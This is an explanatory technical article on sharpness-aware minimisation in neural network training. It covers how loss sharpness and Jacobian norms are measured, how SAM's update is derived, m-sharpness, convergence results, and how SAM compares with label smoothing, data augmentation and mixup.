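# Sharpness-aware minimisation: its effect on loss sharpness and Jacobian norm, compared with label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup

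## What do loss sharpness and Jacobian norm measure?

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for training neural networks to be more accurate on data outside their training set. Ordinary training searches for weights with low training loss, while SAM searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss, so that a small change to the weights raises the loss only slightly.

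Practitioners already used label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup for the same purpose. These methods alter the labels or the inputs but not how the optimiser searches for weights. Comparisons of SAM with these methods rely mainly on two quantities measured on the trained networks. Sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when the weights change, and the Jacobian norm is how strongly the network's outputs respond when the input changes. A network can be very stable to changes in its weights but fragile to changes in its input, or the reverse.

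### Training loss and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with an input x (the pixels of a photograph, say) and a long list of adjustable numbers w, its weights. A network that sorts images into classes produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The loss on a single example grows with the distance between the network's output and the correct label. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The training loss is the average over all n training examples:

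L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training lowers L step by step. Each step computes the gradient of L, the direction in weight space in which L rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

Large networks can memorise their training data, so a low training loss does not guarantee a low test loss. Researchers therefore study the generalisation gap, which MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023) compute as the absolute difference between training loss and test loss in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*. The gap measures overfitting rather than overall quality, so a network that guesses at random on both sets has a gap near zero. A regulariser is any change to training that aims to narrow the gap. The most familiar is weight decay, which penalises the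 squared size of the weights.

### Sharpness: changing the weights

Suppose training has stopped at weights w, and a small vector ε shifts them. To second order, the loss becomes

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·ε + ½ εᵀHε

where H is the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the gradient ∇L is zero, so the Hessian alone decides how quickly the loss climbs. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along one direction in weight space. The largest, λmax, is the curvature along the steepest direction. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues, in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, chose it in 2022 because it was already the common yardstick in work on flat minima. MacDonald and colleagues use the word "sharpness" for λmax itself, and that is its meaning from here on unless another measure is named.

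Other measures look at a finite distance ρ from the weights:

- Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss within that distance: the maximum of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε of length at most ρ.
- Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when ε is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each weight.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) derives what worst-case and average-case sharpness approach as ρ shrinks. At a minimum, worst-case sharpness approaches ½ρ²·λmax, while average-case sharpness approaches ½ρ² times the trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. A minimum with high curvature in a few directions and almost none in millions of others therefore has a large λmax but a low average curvature per direction. Away from a minimum, the gradient also matters. It cancels out of the average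 because random steps go uphill as often as downhill, but it dominates the worst case, which is then roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. A network whose training stopped early can therefore have high worst-case sharpness even if its λmax is small.

Another variant, m-sharpness, splits the training examples into groups of m, finds the worst-case weight change for each group separately, and averages the resulting loss increases. A weight change that greatly raises the loss on one small group may barely affect the full training loss, so m-sharpness can be high where ordinary worst-case sharpness is low.

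A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries, so researchers use power iteration instead of writing it out in full. They start with a random vector, repeatedly multiply it by the Hessian, and rescale it each time until it settles on the direction of greatest curvature. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients. MacDonald and colleagues used this method on random samples of 1,000 training examples when they compared regularisers.

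### Why flat minima looked desirable

The case for flat minima began with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), which pointed out that weights at a sharp minimum need many digits because a small rounding error raises the loss, while rough values are enough at a flat one. Using fewer digits shortens the network's description, and by the principle of minimum description length, a model with a shorter description should overfit less. Their later article *Flat Minima* (1997) describes a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings that all give nearly the same error. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate another reason to prefer flat minima. If the loss surface for test data is a slightly shifted copy of the one for training data, the shift raises the test loss only a little at a flat minimum but a lot at a sharp one.

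Much of the modern interest in sharpness goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016), which trained six networks in two ways, with batches of 256 examples and with batches holding a tenth of the training set. Training accuracy was nearly equal, but the large batches did worse on test data. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, test accuracy fell from 63.1% with small batches to 57.8% with large ones. A worst-case sharpness score (the highest rise in loss inside a small box around the weights, as a percentage of one plus the loss) rose from about 13 to about 422. The loss rose steeply only in a small subspace, around 5% of the directions in their example. Because changing the batch size changed both sharpness and accuracy, the experiment doesn't show whether either caused the other. Keskar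 and colleagues also reported, as a preliminary finding, that remedies such as data augmentation narrowed the generalisation gap for large batches but still left the minima relatively sharp, which suggests that flatness is not the only route to good generalisation.

### The Jacobian: changing the inputs

The input-output Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. With the weights fixed, a small input change Δx shifts the outputs by about J(x)·Δx. There are two usual ways to reduce this matrix to a single number.

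The spectral norm is the largest singular value of J, the greatest factor by which J can stretch a small input change. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries, and it describes average behaviour. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* that if Δx is Gaussian noise with variance s in each pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about s times the squared Frobenius norm. A Jacobian with singular values 3 and 4 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. The spectral norm is like λmax on the weight side because both measure the worst direction, while the Frobenius norm is like the trace because both combine all directions. "Jacobian norm" will mean the spectral norm at training points, as in MacDonald and colleagues' work, unless the Frobenius norm is named.

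The Jacobian norm depends heavily on whether we differentiate the logits or the softmax probabilities. By the chain rule, the softmax Jacobian equals the logit Jacobian multiplied by the derivative of the softmax. The derivative of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. If a network classifies an example correctly and the weights in its last layer then double, the logit Jacobian doubles, but the softmax Jacobian can collapse because the prediction has become more confident. MacDonald and colleagues observed this collapse in an image classifier trained for 90 epochs (full passes over the data) with unsmoothed labels. The logits kept growing, and the softmax Jacobian at the training points shrank towards zero. They note that the network must still have responded to its inputs, because it could tell the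 classes apart. The steep changes lay between the training points, where the Jacobian was not measured. λmax fell to zero in the same run, since the second derivative of cross-entropy also vanishes as the logits grow.

Researchers disagree about whether the Jacobian norm predicts generalisation better when computed on the logits or on the softmax outputs. Novak and colleagues found the logit version less predictive of test performance in fully connected networks and chose the softmax version. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the reverse in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the Frobenius norm had a correlation of 0.414 with test loss before the softmax and only 0.116 after it. For the related task of penalising the Jacobian during training, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative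 Models* (2017) also favours the logits. Differences in architecture may explain part of the disagreement. A Jacobian norm is hard to interpret without knowing which output layer was used, especially in a comparison that includes label smoothing, which acts directly on confidence.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example that separates loss sharpness from Jacobian norm is the model f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, which has one input, one output and two weights. With a single training example, x = 1 and target y = 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly.

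Differentiating the loss twice and setting w₁w₂ = 1 gives a Hessian with w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 1 in both other places. Its determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. The zero belongs to the direction that trades one weight against the other and keeps the product at 1. The other eigenvalue must then equal the trace:

λmax = w₁² + w₂²

The Jacobian is the derivative of f with respect to x, which is just w₁w₂ = 1.

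| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Jacobian | λmax | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The two rows describe the same function. Raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of both networks from 1 to 1.1. With the input at 1, adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the balanced network and from 1 to 2 in the lopsided one. The lopsided network's sharpness is fifty times that of the balanced one.

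Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this also happens in realistic networks. Most of these use the rectifier, or ReLU, an activation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Scaling its input by a positive number c scales its output by c, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next by c leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling divides the curvature with respect to the first layer by c² and multiplies the curvature with respect to the next by c². Every minimum with a non-zero Hessian can therefore be turned into another that makes identical predictions but has an arbitrarily large λmax. The same rescaling can also increase the trace and worst-case sharpness at a fixed radius. Since the two minima generalise equally well, a low λmax cannot be necessary for good generalisation.

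This is a strong objection to treating sharpness as a property of the function, but a weaker one to using it as a practical measurement. The theorem shows that such lopsided weights can be constructed, but not that SGD reaches them from the usual small random weights. Comparing sharpness between networks with the same architecture and initialisation method may therefore still be informative.

Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by scaling the disturbance to each weight by that weight's size. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that rescaling of this kind doesn't affect it. In the toy network, the adjustment multiplies each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights concerned, so every entry becomes 1 and the adjusted λmax is 2 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) achieves a similar invariance by multiplying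 flatness by the squared norm of the weights, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses the adaptive Hessian by default. MacDonald and colleagues measured the plain λmax, so the objection still applies to their sharpness figures.

The Jacobian norm depends only on the function, so rescaling the weights without changing the function does not affect it. However, it does depend on the units of the input, as Dinh and colleagues also noticed. If one network takes pixels as numbers from 0 to 255 and an equivalent network takes them divided by 255, their Jacobians differ by a factor of 255. Jacobian norms are therefore comparable only between networks that use the same preprocessing.

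### Label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup

The three methods compared with SAM all change the examples that the network trains on. Each has one number that sets its strength, and the versions described here are the ones MacDonald and colleagues used.

Label smoothing softens the target. A normal label y is one-hot: 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed mixing it with the uniform distribution over the K classes:

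y → (1 − α)·y + α/K

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

Data augmentation changes the input and keeps the label. With probability p, an altered copy t(x) takes the place of the image x:

(x, y) → (t(x), y) with probability p, otherwise (x, y)

The standard data augmentation for CIFAR images adds a four-pixel border, crops each image back to its original size at a random position, and randomly flips it left to right.

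Mixup blends two training examples, labels included:

(x, y), (x′, y′) → ((1 − θ)·x + θ·x′, (1 − θ)·y + θ·y′)

With θ = 0.3, mixup blends an image of a cat and an image of a dog into one image with the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". It draws a new θ for each blend from the symmetric distribution Beta(β, β). At β = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As β approaches 0, θ is almost always near 0 or 1, which leaves one of the two examples nearly intact. The paper that introduced the method, *mixup* (2017), notes that ordinary training is the limit.

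The perturbation radius ρ sets the strength of SAM and is the distance from the current weights within which SAM searches for high loss. Setting ρ, α or p to zero, or letting β go to zero, gives ordinary training, so all four methods share a baseline. The parameters are not otherwise on a common scale, so α = 0.1 is not necessarily as strong as p = 0.1 or ρ = 0.1. A fair comparison therefore has to run each method across a range of strengths.

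## What does SAM minimise, and how is one training step computed?

SAM's stated objective is to minimise the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. In practice, each training step estimates where that highest loss lies from a single gradient, computed on one batch of examples.

### From a bound to an objective

Foret and colleagues start from an upper limit on the population loss L_D(w), the expected loss on fresh data from the same source as the training set. With high probability over the choice of training set,

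L_D(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

where h is an increasing function. For k weights and n training examples, h is roughly the square root of k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²)/n, plus smaller terms.

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayesian theorem, which bounds the average loss of a model whose weights are drawn at random. The bound loosens as the distribution of those weights moves away from one fixed before training. Foret and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the trained weights and scale it so that nearly every noise vector is shorter than ρ. The highest loss within ρ of the trained weights is then at least about as large as the average loss under noise, so it can replace that average in the bound. To make the bound apply to the trained weights without noise, they assume that adding noise does not lower the population loss. They expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for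 every w.

The bound motivates the method but guarantees very little. For a loss between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and according to the proof, the bound exceeds 1 once ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²·(exp(4n/k) − 1). With ten million weights, 50,000 training images and ρ = 0.05, this happens once the weight vector is longer than 0.007, and trained networks have far longer weight vectors.

Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the right-hand side into parts with familiar meanings:

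[max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) − L(w)] + L(w) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²)

The bracket is worst-case sharpness. After it come the ordinary training loss and a penalty on large weights. Because the exact form of h depends on details of the proof, Foret and colleagues replace it with ordinary weight decay of strength λ, which gives the SAM objective:

min over w of { max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + λ‖w‖² }

Sharpness and loss carry equal weight here. SAM will therefore accept a slightly higher training loss in exchange for a larger drop in sharpness.

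### The first-order shortcut

Solving the inner maximisation exactly would mean running a second optimisation inside every training step. Foret and colleagues approximate the loss near w by a straight line, L(w) + ε·∇L(w). Among all vectors no longer than ρ, the one with the largest dot product with the gradient points along the gradient and uses the full length:

ε̂ = ρ·∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

The outer minimisation needs the gradient of L(w + ε̂) with respect to w. Since ε̂ itself depends on w, the chain rule produces two terms:

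∇L(w + ε̂) + (dε̂/dw)ᵀ·∇L(w + ε̂)

The second involves the loss Hessian, because ε̂ contains a gradient and differentiating it gives second derivatives. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation and keep only ∇L(w + ε̂). Working out the derivative shows what they discard:

(ρ/‖∇L(w)‖)·H·g⊥

Here H is the Hessian at w, and g⊥ is the part of the new gradient ∇L(w + ε̂) that is perpendicular to the old gradient ∇L(w). The term is negligible when the two gradients point the same way. It can become large near a minimum, where dividing by the small ‖∇L(w)‖ magnifies it.

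That matches what Foret and colleagues saw when they trained a small wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without the term. The two updates pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near convergence. Surprisingly, the version without the term, which needs less computation, reached the lower test error. They had no explanation, and the comparison covers one architecture on one dataset.

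### One training step

The resulting algorithm fits around any standard optimiser. With SGD and learning rate η, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient g of its loss at w.
2. Compute ε̂ = ρ·g/‖g‖ and move temporarily uphill to w + ε̂.
3. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at w + ε̂.
4. Return to w and update it: w ← w − η·g′.

The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of a step.

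The perturbation radius ρ is the only new setting. Foret and colleagues tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5, scored them on a held-out tenth of the training set, and recommend 0.05 as a default. This is the length of the whole weight change, so if it were spread evenly over ten million weights, each would move by about 0.000016. Tuning ρ can still help. For a PyramidNet (a deep residual network that widens gradually) on CIFAR-100, they report 19.7% test error without SAM, 15.4% at ρ = 0.05 and 14.6% at the tuned value of 0.2. They also tried random weight changes of fixed length, and changes limited by their largest single entry instead of their overall length. Both gave lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

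The network with two weights, whose loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows the arithmetic. At (2, 1) the product is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2), which has length √5 ≈ 2.236. With ρ = 0.1, the uphill move is

ε̂ = 0.1·(1, 2)/2.236 ≈ (0.045, 0.089)

At the shifted point (2.045, 1.089), the loss is 0.754 and the gradient is about (1.337, 2.510). SAM subtracts a tenth of that gradient from the original weights.

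| Method | Gradient used | New weights | New loss | w₁² − w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (1.9, 0.8) | 0.135 | 2.97 |
| SAM | (1.337, 2.510) | (1.866, 0.749) | 0.079 | 2.92 |

Most of SAM's advantage in loss comes from taking a longer step, which a higher learning rate would also achieve. The last column, w₁² − w₂², measures how unequal the weights are and starts at 3. The flattest perfect fit is the balanced one at (1, 1). Gradient descent with very small steps would leave w₁² − w₂² unchanged, but SAM tends to even the weights out because it gives the larger weight a slightly bigger share of the correction. It changes w₂ by 1.88 times as much as w₁, compared with twice as much for gradient descent.

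Both shortcuts cause little error in this example, though they cause more in real networks. Here, the true highest loss within distance 0.1 exceeds SAM's estimate by about 0.0001, and the dropped term would have changed the gradient by roughly 0.1%.

### Why small groups of examples matter

The bound concerns the highest loss on the full training set, with one weight change shared by all n examples. The algorithm finds a new weight change for each batch. On several processors it goes further: Foret and colleagues split the batch, let each device compute its own ε̂ from its share of m examples, and average the resulting gradients. This changes the objective to

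min over w of the average, over groups of m examples, of [max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the group's loss at w + ε]

so the sharpness that SAM penalises is m-sharpness. What began as a computational convenience turned out to help. When Foret and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with different values of m, smaller groups tended to give lower test error.

The choice of m strongly affects test error. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) compared ordinary training, training with random weight changes, SAM with a perturbation computed on the full training set (n-SAM), and SAM with m = 128. Only SAM with m = 128 substantially improved test error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

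Judged by the PAC-Bayesian bound, SAM with m = 128 should be the worst of the perturbation methods, yet it was the only one that clearly worked. The PAC-Bayesian argument applies most directly to random noise. Replacing the noise with a maximum loosens the bound, and giving each group its own maximum loosens it further, because an average of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the average. Low m-sharpness is not a sufficient explanation either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that on CIFAR-10, SAM with batches of 1,024 reached a flatter minimum by this measure than ordinary training with batches of 128, but had a higher test error (6.80% against 6.17%).

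They tested two simple explanations for the benefit of small m and found little support for either. The first was that smaller groups make the inner maximisation easier to solve in a single step. A single step did fall well short for large groups. At m = 1,024, a 100-step search on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network found up to ten times as much sharpness as a single step did. But training with ten uphill steps did not noticeably improve results on CIFAR-10 and only moved the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05. The second explanation was batch normalisation, which rescales activations using batch statistics and is known to regularise more strongly with small batches. The benefit of small m remained when they replaced it with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch.

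Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, offer a better explanation. It is easiest to follow for unnormalised SAM, a variant whose uphill move is ρ times the gradient itself. For a group with loss L_B and Hessian H_B, the update gradient is then, to first order,

∇L_B + ρ·H_B·∇L_B = ∇[L_B + (ρ/2)·‖∇L_B‖²]

SAM therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the squared gradient of each group. A small group's gradient is the full gradient plus noise, and the noise adds to the squared length. Averaged over random groups of m examples, the penalty becomes

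(ρ/2)·‖∇L‖² + (ρ/2m)·tr(V)

where V is the covariance of the gradients of individual examples and tr(V) is its trace. Going from m = 128 to m = 16 makes the second term eight times stronger. Near a minimum of the cross-entropy loss, V is close to the loss Hessian, so the term is approximately a penalty on the Hessian's trace. In n-SAM it vanishes, because a perturbation computed on the whole training set has no sampling noise. Standard SAM, with its fixed-length move, has no such tidy formula, but Luo and colleagues show that its penalty also grows as m falls, under a condition on how the individual gradients are distributed.

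*VASSO* (2025) disputes this kind of account. It reports a case in which results get worse as m shrinks, even with a carefully tuned ρ. It also reports that a variant called SAM-db loses accuracy, although it computes its weight perturbations from batches the same size as standard SAM's, so the gradients are equally noisy. The first finding limits how far the rule extends. The second is weaker evidence against Luo and colleagues' account, because their trace term depends on both gradients coming from the same examples, as well as on the amount of noise. Noise from two independent batches averages out of the product H_B·∇L_B.

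### How faithful is a single uphill step?

Foret and colleagues checked the straight-line approximation by taking several smaller uphill steps, pulling each back inside the radius if it went outside. For most of training, a single step found nearly the same weight change. Near convergence on CIFAR-10, five steps found a weight change with about 3% higher loss per batch than one step did, but test error was 2.77% with either. On CIFAR-100, test error fell from 16.72% with one step to 16.60% with five.

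Solving the stated problem more accurately brings surprisingly little benefit. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, attribute this to a common misreading of the algorithm. SAM computes a gradient at w + ε̂ but applies it at w, so it is not descending from the worst nearby point. They argue that the gradient from w + ε̂ works because, when applied at w, it points closer to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w does, so stepping against it moves the weights away from that high-loss point.

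They prove a version of this for a quadratic loss that curves upwards in every direction. If the two gradients are not parallel, the loss far enough from w is higher along g′ than along g. Some combination of g and g′ gives a higher loss still, so SAM's direction is an improvement but not the best available. Plots of the loss around a residual network during CIFAR-100 training show the same thing, though how accurately g′ points towards the peak varies widely from one moment to another. Extra uphill steps can make the direction less accurate, because the path curves and the final gradient may have little relation to the direction from w to the peak.

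Chen and Zhou's alternative, XSAM, searches for the peak explicitly. Once per epoch it measures the loss in 20 to 40 directions within the plane spanned by the uphill move and the final gradient, then steps away from the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, SAM scored 80.93% with one uphill step and 80.65% with four, while XSAM scored 81.27% and 81.37%. Ordinary SGD scored 78.55% in their CIFAR-100 tests, so SAM with one uphill step already achieves most of XSAM's improvement over SGD. On ImageNet, XSAM's gain over SAM was 0.18 points.

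### Fixing the radius or fixing the loss rise

A different complaint concerns ρ itself. Expanding the loss at the shifted point gives

L(w + ε̂) ≈ L(w) + ρ·‖∇L(w)‖ + ½·ε̂ᵀHε̂

Curvature appears only in the last term. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, argue that the middle term dominates for most of training, so SAM mainly penalises large gradients and reaches the curvature only late, when gradients have become small. Their method, LE-SAM, fixes the first-order rise in loss at a budget σ and works out the radius from it:

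ρₜ = σ/‖∇L(w)‖

with a tiny constant added to the denominator for stability. The middle term then equals σ everywhere, which, they argue, leaves curvature as the main signal. Because the radius explodes as the gradient vanishes, they cap it and shrink σ to zero over the final epochs.

LE-SAM beat SAM by 1.34 points on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 (81.51% against 80.17%) and by 0.71 points on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The theoretical case for LE-SAM is less convincing than these results. Like SAM, it treats the weight change ε̂ as a constant when it computes the final gradient, so its update is still ∇L(w + ε̂), with a different length of ε̂. To first order, SAM's update is the gradient of L + ρ·‖∇L‖ and LE-SAM's is the gradient of L + σ·log‖∇L‖, so LE-SAM still penalises the gradient norm, but through its logarithm. The logarithmic penalty has a stronger effect when gradients are small, which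 may be why the method helps.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) also rejects a fixed radius, because it may be too small to leave a very sharp basin and larger than necessary in a flat region. Its method adjusts ρ at each step as local sharpness changes. In *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call SAM highly sensitive to ρ and add a step that probes the loss surface before the perturbation. Foret and colleagues' results suggest that this overstates the problem for standard image classifiers, where the untuned default of ρ = 0.05 kept most of the gain.

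### Does SAM converge with a constant radius?

Gradient descent takes smaller steps near a minimum because the gradient shrinks. SAM's uphill step always has length ρ, however small the gradient is, so the update always uses a gradient computed at a distance ρ uphill from the current weights.

Oikonomou and Loizou (2026) solve the simplest case, f(x) = x²/2, exactly in *Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. With learning rate η between 0 and 2, SAM has a cycle that alternates between +a and −a, where a = ηρ/(2 − η). With η = ρ = 0.1, a is about 0.0053. Starting from a, SAM evaluates the gradient uphill at 0.1053, where it is also 0.1053, then subtracts a tenth of that gradient from a and lands at −0.0053. Starting points further out than a move inwards and closer ones move outwards, and none converges to the minimum unless it lands exactly on it.

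Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, showed how general the problem is. For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowls with a guaranteed minimum curvature) and full-batch gradients, SAM reaches the minimum if the learning rate shrinks as the planned number of steps T grows. The cycle above shows why, since a shrinks with η. For neural network losses, which are not convex, they guarantee only that the average squared gradient norm is at most β²ρ² plus a term that falls as 1/T, where β limits the curvature. They also constructed examples in which a remainder of order ρ² never disappears. With random batches, such a remainder appears in their bounds for every class of smooth loss they studied, including convex ones.

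Adly and Le (2026), in *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, show that on a quadratic with curvature β and a learning rate of 1/β, SAM's gradient norm settles at a floor of exactly βρ. Their remedy keeps the radius ρ fixed while the gradient is large and makes it proportional to the gradient once the gradient is small. They prove that the gradient then goes to zero. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, SAM still had a gradient norm of 0.003 after 800,001 gradient evaluations, while a clipped variant reached 10⁻⁸ after 174,433 and plain gradient descent needed only 87,228. The rule requires an upper bound on the curvature, which is rarely known for a large network.

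Oikonomou and Loizou reach a similar rule by examining how much the uphill move distorts the gradient relative to its size. Standard SAM's distortion can grow without limit near a minimum, and unnormalised SAM's can do so where gradients are large. They prove that a rule based on the gradient norm alone can keep the distortion bounded in general only if the move is at most proportional to the gradient norm when gradients are small, and at most a fixed distance when they are large. Their method satisfies this by dividing the gradient by an estimate of local curvature. Its convergence guarantees assume full-batch gradients. In mini-batch experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the version that estimates curvature from the loss had the best mean accuracy in all four settings, ahead of tuned SAM.

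LE-SAM does the opposite of this advice. It enlarges the radius as the gradient shrinks and relies on a cap and a final fade-out to keep training stable. Exact convergence may also be undesirable. Si and Yun plot SAM's path on (xy − 1)², which is twice the loss of the two-weight network. Gradient descent and unnormalised SAM stop at the first minimum they reach, while standard SAM keeps bouncing across the valley and drifts along it to (1, 1), the flattest point. With the settings of the worked example, each bounce near the valley floor reduces w₁² − w₂² by roughly 0.2%. A radius that vanishes at every minimum would let SAM settle, but it would also remove the cause of that drift. Adly and Le accordingly do not claim that their trajectories end at flatter minima.

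## Does SAM reduce sharpness, and which kind?

In experiments, SAM usually gives a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue (λmax) than ordinary training, by a factor of about 2 to 73. Proofs show that SAM reduces λmax when each step uses the whole training set, but the Hessian trace when each step uses a single example. They don't cover batches of ordinary size, which lie between these cases.

### The curvature term in SAM's loss

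To second order, SAM's uphill move raises the loss by a gradient term, ρ·‖g‖, and a curvature term, (ρ²/2)·(gᵀHg/‖g‖²), where g is the gradient ∇L(w) and H is the Hessian. The fraction in the second term is the curvature along the gradient, a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. It equals the largest eigenvalue, λmax, only when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With ρ = 0.05 and a curvature of 24, the two terms are equal when the gradient has length 0.6. For longer gradients, SAM mostly penalises the gradient. At a minimum the gradient term is zero, so only the curvature term distinguishes one minimum from another.

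*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) shows which minima different versions of the loss favour as ρ shrinks to zero. The worst-case loss favours minima with the smallest λmax, and the average-case loss favours those with the smallest trace, as their small-radius limits suggest. But the loss at w + ε̂, which SAM evaluates, favours minima whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest.

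An optimiser that truly minimised L(w + ε̂) would settle where the gradient lies along the direction of least curvature, because a step of length ρ raises the loss least there. This is possible because the direction of the gradient near a minimum depends on the side from which the weights approach. The result is surprising, since a minimum with one very low Hessian eigenvalue can still be extremely sharp in other directions.

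SAM avoids this outcome because its other approximation ignores how ε̂ changes with w. The resulting update pushes the gradient towards the steepest direction instead. Either approximation alone gives the wrong prediction, but together they restore the intended effect.

### How bouncing across a valley lowers λmax

On a quadratic loss with full-batch gradients, Wen and colleagues prove that SAM eventually oscillates along the direction of greatest curvature. Once the oscillation has settled, the component of w along that direction changes sign at every step but keeps its size. If the learning rate times λmax is 0.1, the component along a direction with half the curvature shrinks to 0.475 of its previous size at every step, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps.

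In an overparameterised network the minima typically form a connected valley floor, and the curvature across the valley varies from place to place. While SAM bounces from wall to wall, the gradient at the shifted point contains a small term that points along the floor. This term is (ρ²/2) times the gradient of the curvature in the bounce direction. Since that direction is the steepest one, each step moves the weights along the floor by about

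−(ηρ²/2)·∇λmax

Full-batch SAM therefore slowly performs gradient descent on λmax. The number of steps it needs is a problem-dependent constant times 1/(ηρ²), which is 4,000 for η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

The proof for general losses requires the loss to be four times continuously differentiable, the minima to form a smooth surface on which the Hessian keeps the same rank, and λmax to stay strictly above the second eigenvalue. It also requires η and ρ to be small, and ρ to be small compared with η. Networks with ReLU activations aren't smooth enough, and the common settings η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05 don't make ρ/η small. Tiwary and Aananth (2024), in *1st-Order Magic*, make a similar objection to applying results for vanishing ρ to SAM with ρ = 0.05.

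Theorems about valleys of finite minima don't cover cross-entropy on data that a network can separate perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Moon, Si and Yun (2026) point out in *Minor First, Major Last* that most theory of SAM assumes finite minima, as with squared loss. They study the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, in linear networks whose layers multiply each input coordinate by its own weight. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end up with the same direction of weights. With two layers and a single example (1, 2), gradient descent comes to rely on the larger coordinate, while from some starting points the network trained with SAM relies more on the smaller one during training, or its weights shrink towards zero.

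The effect of alignment is also in dispute. *X-SAM* (2026) reports that SAM tends to converge to sharp regions when the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector is below 90 degrees, and it proposes suppressing the gradient's component along that eigenvector. In the full-batch theory, alignment with the same eigenvector produces the flattening. The two claims are hard to compare because an eigenvector v has no preferred sign, so a gradient at 60 degrees to v is at 120 degrees to −v.

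### One example at a time

With a batch size of one, SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian. For a network with a single output that fits an example perfectly, the Hessian of that example's loss has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so its largest eigenvalue equals its trace. Near the minimum, that example's gradient points almost exactly along the corresponding eigenvector. Each step therefore lowers the trace for the example just drawn and, averaged over examples, the trace of the full Hessian. Wen and colleagues prove that the weights follow this path of decreasing trace with high probability when the learning rate η and perturbation radius ρ are small.

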